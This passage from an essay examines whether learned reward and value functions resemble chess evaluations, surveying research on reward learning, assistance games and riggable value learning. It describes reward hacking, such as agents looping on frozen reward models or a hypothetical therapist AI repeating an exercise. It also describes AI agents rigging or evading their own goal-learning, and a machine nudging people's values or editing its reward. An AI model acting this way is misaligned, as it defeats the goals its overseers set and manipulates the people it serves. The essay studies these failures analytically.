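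The first theorem generalises this to any degree of conflation above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true average of −1. For a degree of 0.1, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. The example with M at 20 shows that these bounds are much stricter than necessary.

### How ordinary reward learning produces conflation

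Two more theorems concern where such a proxy might come from. Suppose a person compares clips by the sum of their rewards plus the value of their final states, because she cares about what happens next. The standard formula for reward models assumes she adds up only the rewards.

In the simplest case, both clips start in the same state and last a single step. The reward of the starting state is the same in both, so it cancels, and her choice depends only on which next state has the higher value. The reward model is fitted to her choices using rewards alone, so the rewards it learns for the next states differ by exactly as much as their values do. The second theorem, which describes complete conflation, is that with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant.

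The third theorem applies this to the three-state environment. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the learned rewards are about 0, 18.6 and 19.8, ignoring the constant. Under these rewards, staying in the middle state earns 18.6 per step, and moving on earns less than 0.4. Any M above about 1.01 leads to the same result. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

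People seem to choose in roughly this way. Marklund and colleagues see signs of conflation in the results of Christiano and colleagues and in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, an agent with a frozen reward model stayed at the top of a ladder that it had to pass to reach a key.

Some environments are less fragile than the three-state one. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and some high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. Their most realistic example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive–compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for gradually longer periods. A reward model trained on choices between transcripts of good sessions would probably reward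 these early successes. Because the rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, the program might get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem covers only their own example and that they have no general theorem showing that the two conditions lead to harm. They also think their definition is too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist example is hypothetical, and a company would presumably notice and fix that fault. Still, the mathematics shows that a small amount of conflation is not always a small problem. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems meet both conditions.

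### Preferences about the quality of moves

A person comparing two clips may judge how good the decisions in them were rather than add up the rewards. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each of them half the time, but nearly everyone would prefer the first.

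Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a formula based on *regret*, the amount that a clip's decisions lose compared with the best ones available. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The negative of the regret for a single action is its *optimal advantage*:

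A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse one has a negative advantage. In chess, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a move that preserves a win has an advantage of 0, and a blunder that turns a win into a loss has an advantage of −2. In tests with human preferences, the regret formula did better than the standard one.

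Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people choose by regret but developers fit the standard formula, the network learns the advantage, which the developers then unknowingly use as a reward. This would do no harm if the network learned the advantage perfectly. On average, the advantage equals r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward plus the shaping theorem's extra term, with V* as Φ. The best policies therefore stay the same, and the agent usually learns them faster.

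In the earlier example with three states, the agent's behaviour depends on the kind of judgement people express, even though both kinds come from people who think ahead. When the learned reward was the value of each state, the agent stayed in the middle for ever, because it was rewarded on every step for being in a good state. If the learned reward were the advantage of each action, the agent would move on, because its reward would be about −1.19 for each step it stayed and 0 for moving on.

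Real networks learn the advantage only approximately, and Knox and colleagues found that small errors can matter greatly. If the scores along some loop add up to slightly more than zero, an agent without discounting can collect an unlimited total by repeating the loop forever, so it never finishes its task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will always finish, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences, the researchers compared agents that treated the learned scores as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest score. Their performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them. Adding comparisons that included time after the end of a task, when nothing more can be earned, reduced the errors in the scores but did not eliminate them.

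An agent that takes the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because it uses what it learned from people as an evaluation and never adds up the scores. Knox and colleagues suggest that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT were doing something close to this at the time. The developers treated each reply as a separate task, with no credit for what came later in the conversation. That choice is sensible if the reward model has learned how good a reply is compared with the best alternative, but odd if it has learned a reward. If the model has learned the comparison, that would help explain why the method worked so well with a formula that describes people so poorly. Adding up the same scores over a long conversation would then be risky.

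### Separating goals from beliefs

How a judge rates a move depends on what the judge believes. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure, and a person wrongly believes that a robot which leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which it heads left, towards what is really a dead end. A system that has an accurate map of the grid, and assumes that she has one too, can explain her choice only by inferring that she likes something on the left.

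Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn two functions from her choices at once. The score of a clip is the sum of its rewards plus V(s_T), her own estimate of how well things will go from its last state:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The estimate *V* can be wrong, so the agent can treat her liking for the left side as a belief about where it leads. The agent includes that belief in *V*, then discards *V* and keeps *r*. Similarly, if a chess player often chooses clips in which her opponent loses a queen, the agent can use *V* to represent her belief that this usually helps her win, and *r* to represent winning as her only goal.

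We can tell the two functions apart because *V* applies only to the last state of a clip, while *r* applies to every state along the way. When two clips end in the same position, *V* is the same for both, so only *r* can make the player prefer one. If one clip includes capturing a queen and she still has no preference between them, capturing queens is not among her aims. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, any pair of functions that fits all her choices contains a reward that expresses her real goals, even if her beliefs are false. The main condition is that she judges each clip by imagining how things would continue, using the same beliefs about the world each time.

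The method was tested on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, and the method recovered the same reward from each. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, given that about 900 comparisons had been enough to teach a robot a backflip. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

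Simulated people choose exactly according to the formula, but real people may not. If people choose only by the rewards in a clip, the method still works, with *V* equal to zero. If they choose by the quality of the moves and have false beliefs about the world, it can fail, and evidence from Knox and colleagues suggests that people do choose somewhat in this way. Researchers can compare the formulas by how well each predicts real choices, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that two accounts of a person can predict all her choices equally well and differ completely on what she wants.

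## Two ways to defend the comparison

The argument from chess to human values fails because "value" means a forecast in its premises and an end in itself in its conclusion. A defender can try to repair it in two ways. The first is to give a machine a short fixed goal, such as "do what people value", and have it estimate what people value as AlphaZero estimates its chances of winning. The second is to argue that human values are themselves learned evaluations, so "value" has the same meaning throughout.

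### A fixed goal with unknown content

LessWrong's *value learning* traces the fixed-goal approach to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Daniel Dewey objected that an agent trained simply to collect rewards may end up maximising particular rewards that diverge from what people value. His own agent considers many possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. It takes the action *a* with the highest value of

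Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here *h* is a possible complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and *U* is a possible utility function. The outer sum accounts for uncertainty about what will happen, and the inner sum accounts for uncertainty about which utility function is right. AlphaZero is the special case in which one utility function has probability 1, so only the outer sum remains.

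*Value learners & wireheading*, an online post, explains the design with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the goal of delivering to your home and 30% to your workplace, and a correct delivery scores 1. Flying straight to your home then has an expected value of 0.7. If the drone can phone you first to ask, and phoning lowers the score by 0.05, then phoning has an expected value of 0.95, so it phones. Nobody had to program it to ask, because its uncertainty about the goal gives asking the higher expected value.

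People still have to supply the list of utility functions, their starting probabilities and the rule for updating them. The rule matters most because it determines what a phone call or a choice is evidence of, and behaviour alone cannot show that.

### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modeled this kind of uncertainty as a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine both receive reward according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The machine therefore has a reason to watch and ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach, even when teaching makes the task take longer.

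Suppose an assistant is choosing for a player between the quiet move and the rook capture from the first worked example. It thinks she is equally likely to be playing for points in the usual way or to need a win. In the first case, the quiet move is worth 0.65 to her and the capture 0.50. In the second, they are worth 0.40 and 0.45. The quiet move averages 0.525 and the capture 0.475, so an assistant that cannot ask her which case applies plays the quiet move. One that can ask is able to pick the better move in each case, for an average of 0.55, so her answer is worth up to 0.025 of a point.

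The averages depend on a choice of scale. If a win in the last round brings a prize, one could score it as 10 instead of 1. The capture then averages 2.5 and the quiet move 2.325, and an assistant that cannot ask takes the rook. Her best move in each situation is the same on either scale, so watching her play in those situations won't show which scale is right. Whoever sets up the game has to decide how much a win in one case counts against half a point in the other.

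An assistance game also assumes that the person knows her own reward function, at least well enough to act on it. That is reasonable for a chess player in the last round of a tournament, but people are often unsure what they want from a career or a marriage. London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that standard decision theory deals with uncertainty about facts and takes values as fixed. If a person is uncertain about her own values, a machine that learns everything she knows about them will still be uncertain.

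### Goals defined by reflection

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed defining the goal by what people would want on reflection, instead of by what they want now. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines that people describe a set of values on a piece of paper, seal it in an envelope and tell an agent to realise whatever values the paper describes. The agent's goal stays the same while its beliefs about the paper improve. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is in effect a suggestion for what to write on the paper. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the institute he co-founded, cites Bostrom's chapter for the need to build agents that reliably learn what to value.

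This does make the content of human values an estimate. With a different paper in the envelope, a successful learner would reach different conclusions, and the paper can show that a conclusion is wrong. The end of the reflection corresponds to the end of a game, but AlphaZero finished a great many games during training, and nobody has ever finished a reflection of this kind.

A defender can reply that an estimate may be good even if nobody will ever check it. Astronomers can estimate the temperature at the centre of a star because they have tested the same physics in places they can reach. Researchers could similarly test a model of reflection over short periods by asking people a question, giving them a month and some relevant facts, and seeing whether the model predicted their new answers.

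Such tests would be useful, but they compare one opinion with a slightly later one. Thrun had to give the final results of games extra weight to keep NeuroChess from settling on a useless evaluation function, but a model of reflection has no final results to weight.

### Whether there is one answer to estimate

A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, even if nobody can calculate it, but human values may not be definite. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that when someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions she decided against may weaken. If those intuitions also bear on another dilemma, the order in which she considers the two could determine what she concludes.

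For example, suppose that kindness has a strength of 6 for her, honesty 5 and loyalty 4.5. Suppose also that the stronger intuition wins each dilemma and the loser drops by 1. If she weighs honesty against kindness first, honesty loses and falls to 4, so it then loses to loyalty as well. If she weighs honesty against loyalty first, honesty wins. She starts with the same values and makes no mistake by her own standards in either case, yet she ends up with different views on whether to be honest or loyal.

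Real reflection would be less tidy, and other people would influence it. Critics of coherent extrapolated volition argue that the mood in which someone first hears an argument can affect whether she accepts it, that a person with different experiences would have different values, and that there is no standard way to make somebody wiser. Its defenders reply that an indefinite answer can still exclude a great deal. After long reflection, a thousand versions of a person might disagree about honesty and loyalty but all reject torture for fun. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on such agreement, since it is meant to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge.

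The defenders' answer seems right, but how far it supports the comparison depends on how much people would agree about, which nobody knows. It also means that the machine estimates a range of answers instead of a single best one, and people would need a further rule for choosing within that range.

New circumstances also create gaps. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala uses the case to argue that a record of people's preferences is not enough to extend their values to new situations, because it leaves out their reasons. A machine that knew the reasons might have predicted the ruling, but it is less obvious that a correct answer already existed in 1850 for it to discover.

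Combining the values of many people is even harder. Three people can rank three options so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, which leaves the group with no first choice. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on a group of theorems from ethics about objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. He thinks they appear to rule out a single formal definition of what is good, and in his subtitle he gives this as a reason not to build an advanced AI with a utility function.

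So somebody has to choose a procedure, which means deciding whose wishes count, what information people receive, in what order they consider things, and how to combine the results. A change to any of these could matter in the way that counting stalemate as a win mattered for AlphaZero, though the consequences would be much harder to see. Chess players also chose their rules, but anybody can read those rules and work out what they imply for a finished game. The designers of a reflection procedure would be committing people to an outcome without being able to work it out beforehand.

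### A learner that can influence the answer

A further difficulty arises when a machine acts while still learning what to aim at. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child wondering whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10 and succeeding as a doctor brings 1.

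Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If it wants the highest reward under whatever goal it ends up with, it asks its mother and gets a reward of 10. It learns nothing from her answer, since it already knew what both parents would say, and it has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They call a process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter. The same child and the same questions can fall into either category, depending on what the parents would say:

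| What the child believes about its parents | What asking does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Reveals a fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Reveals one parent's view, but the choice of parent matters if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Selects the goal | Riggable |

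An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever its goal, the child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father.

A chess example shows why the middle row may not be safe, even though the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing one parent over the other. A coin toss decides whether a program plays White and gets a reward for a White win, or plays Black and gets a reward if White fails to win. Before the toss, the program may swap the two rewards but not the colours. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program is rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

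No legal move in chess does anything like this. A player can bring about checkmate or avoid it but cannot change what counts as checkmate. The swap happens outside the game, where somebody tells the program what to aim for, and AlphaZero's training gave it no access to that step.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked:

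- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and got 9.9. The ordinary agent walked to the mother first to make the goal official, and got 9.5.
- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. As long as it had not asked, its rules gave each goal a weight of one half, so it went for the money and expected 4.9. By the correct standard it got −0.1, while the counterfactual agent got 0.9.
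- When each parent was equally likely to say either, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 on average by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and got 5.0.

The agent in the second case knew what it would be told and stayed away to avoid hearing it. An evaluation function doesn't learn to do this, because it has no stake in which results the rules assign.

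The remedy resembles Bostrom's envelope example. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can find out what the envelope contains but cannot change it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so. Coherent extrapolated volition can take this last form, as long as the imagined reflection excludes the agent's influence.

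Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an uninfluenceable learning process requires people to get a lot right in advance, because a process they can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. People may also need to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". In the grid experiment, the mother's answer was correct because the researchers had chosen a default in which the agent goes to her.

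One way to avoid the problem is to finish the learning before the agent starts to act, as AlphaZero's makers did with the aim of chess. The disadvantage appeared in the Atari experiments, where agents exploited errors in the frozen reward models and nobody was there to correct them. Another way is to design the agent so that its present values give it no reason to steer what it learns next. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an "indifferent" agent.

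An assistance game rules out rigging by assuming that the person's reward function is a fact the machine cannot change. Real people are easier to influence, and Sotala sees this as an opportunity. He suggests that if there is no single correct set of values for a person to arrive at, a machine might nudge her towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, provided her present values approve of the nudging. The child who asks its mother does the same thing, but without the consent. Whether consent is enough depends on how freely the person gave it, and the machine would have an incentive to influence that too.

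Within these limits, the fixed-goal defence gives a coherent account of how a machine could be uncertain about human values and learn more about them. It also keeps the distinction found in chess between a fixed objective and a learned evaluation. But chess provides no evidence that "what people would want on reflection" works as an aim in the way that checkmate does.

### Human values as learned evaluations

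The other defence starts from psychology. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that sum up situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. He thinks the brain stores much of this value in the good or bad feeling that a concept carries. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then start to dread any conversation that might lead to an invitation. The fear spreads backwards from an event to what usually comes before it, much as the values of finished games spread back through the table for noughts and crosses.

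The feelings also depend on circumstances, as a good evaluation should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when deprived of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Sotala distinguishes between values that would survive if the original reward stopped and instrumental values that would fade. He says his account is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

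Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, gives a similar account in *Reward Function Design*. People are born with a reward function, under which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and various social events are rewarding. A learning algorithm trains a value function to approximate future reward. People plan using the learned value function because the reward arrives only after they act. This part of the account is close to how AlphaZero works.

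The parallel fails when the learned evaluation and the innate reward disagree. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would trigger plenty of innate reward, but they act on their learned evaluation that taking it is bad. Some people change the reward itself: an alcoholic may take disulfiram, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone. If AlphaZero's evaluation of a position disagrees with the result of the game, everybody agrees that the evaluation is wrong. In the drug case, most people would say that the learned evaluation is right and the innate reward is wrong.

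Byrnes points out that this looks reassuring only because we are the agents in the example. A programmer who wrote a machine's reward function would be alarmed if the machine learned to avoid that reward and then edited the function.

Human reward is also less separate from learning than a chess result is. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels a reward at that moment, purely from thinking. Byrnes believes that the brain contains learned predictors which feed into the reward itself, so that a person can feel for a suffering friend who is far away as well as for one in the room. If he is right, what people have learned helps to determine what they find rewarding, whereas the rules of chess determine who has won regardless of what the program has learned.

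### Whether people are trying to get reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) makes two objections to the view that, if human values are forecasts of reward, everything people care about is a means to getting it. The view would reduce science, love and greatness to ways of triggering innate signals. It would also imply that the best life is one spent pressing a button that triggers those signals, yet people treat similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can resist it when they think about it.

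De Font-Reaulx also finds two problems with the obvious alternative, that the reward consists in achieving what people want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. People acquire such goals by learning, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. The goals also seem to have a different function in the mind from simple signals such as the taste of sugar.

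His own proposal is that reward signals are *evidence* of something else, which he calls basic value. In the usual learning rule, the error in an estimate is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

where *r* is the reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after it. A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1 has an error of 1 if it expected nothing, so it raises its estimate of the sound. De Font-Reaulx keeps the rule but treats *r* as a noisy observation. He compares it to the signal that the retina sends to the brain, which updates a person's sense of how far away a tree is, although what she sees is the tree and not the signal. A drug or a reward button then resembles an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. They can also correct an estimate by reasoning, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

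This makes human values look more like a chess evaluation than Byrnes's account does, because the estimates are again about something beyond the signal. The comparison also depends on how accurate the signals are. De Font-Reaulx notes that the estimates approach basic value if the signals are right on average and some technical conditions hold. If basic value lay in healthy eating but the signal followed sugar, the learner's estimates would not approach basic value. AlphaZero cannot have this problem, because its signal is the result of the game.

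For him, basic value is whatever quantity the mind represents and aims at, and he does not claim that it exists outside the mind. In the same way, one could explain the behaviour of a man who lives for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. He says that whether anything makes the mind's estimates of basic value accurate is a further question, but it is the main question for the comparison with chess.

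### Chess expertise and moral judgment

*Value systematization*, an online essay, discusses how an agent's scattered values may turn into a few general ones. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful. An exchange in the comments addresses the comparison directly. One reader asked why a mind that cares about several things would ever rewrite itself to care about something simpler. The author replied that unsystematic values leave many cases undefined, such as what to do when two moral rules conflict, and that a capable mind would notice this and want to fix it.

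Another commenter, apparently Sotala, thought people could fix it without any explicit theory. Someone torn between two rules might follow a gut feeling about which matters more in that case, and the decision would then become part of how she understands both rules. With each new case, the rules would gain exceptions and become harder to put into words.

He compared this to the chess player Josh Waitzkin's description of learning the game. A beginner learns how the pieces move and what each is worth, then principles for coordinating them, and then so many exceptions that the original piece values no longer seem firm. A strong player judges a knight by its relation to everything around it. The commenter suggested that if moral reasoning is a skill like chess, a person's moral preferences are like an expert's preferences about where to put each piece. He also thought that Waitzkin's willingness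 to accept competing truths resembled mature moral thinking as some accounts describe it, in which a person can use several moral systems without committing to any one.

A reader objected that chess "really does have an objectively correct value systemization", which is to win the game. On this view, an expert's flexibility only means she isn't too attached to rules of thumb, which she can always check against that goal. The reader compared her to the philosopher Max Stirner's egoist, who uses honesty or money as rough guides to self-interest and drops them when they stop serving it.

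The first commenter saw no contradiction, replying that the same mechanism could operate whether the correct standard was objective or subjective. It depends on the mind feeling that one alternative is better than another and using that feeling to shape what it does next. He wrote that the mechanism that learns from feedback doesn't really distinguish between an objective source, such as losing a game, and a judgment that the outcome was good by the person's existing values. He agreed that not getting too attached to partial systems also fairly described what he had in mind for morality.

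His reply is correct about the mechanism. The update rule for noughts and crosses works with any numbers in the entries for finished games. If the programmer swapped the entries for wins and losses, the program would learn to lose just as smoothly under the same rule. So chess players and moral agents may well acquire their judgment in the same way, moving gradually from rules to exceptions.

For the same reason, the mechanism can't show that what it has learned is right. A chess player who comes to feel that early queen attacks are strong will keep losing to people who know how to meet them. But suppose someone tells a friend a comforting lie, judges by her present values that it went well, and lies a little more readily next time. If her values shift with each lie, she may approve of every step and end up with values she would once have found appalling. Samuel fixed the piece-advantage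 term in his checkers program to prevent a milder form of this drift.

People do get some feedback that doesn't depend much on their opinions, such as pain, hunger, or a friend who stops speaking to them after discovering a lie. The friend's reaction can correct a mistaken belief the person who lied had about what the lie would lead to. It corrects her values only if she already cares about the friendship or accepts that the friend has a right to be angry. A person who cared about neither could learn from the same reaction to lie more carefully.
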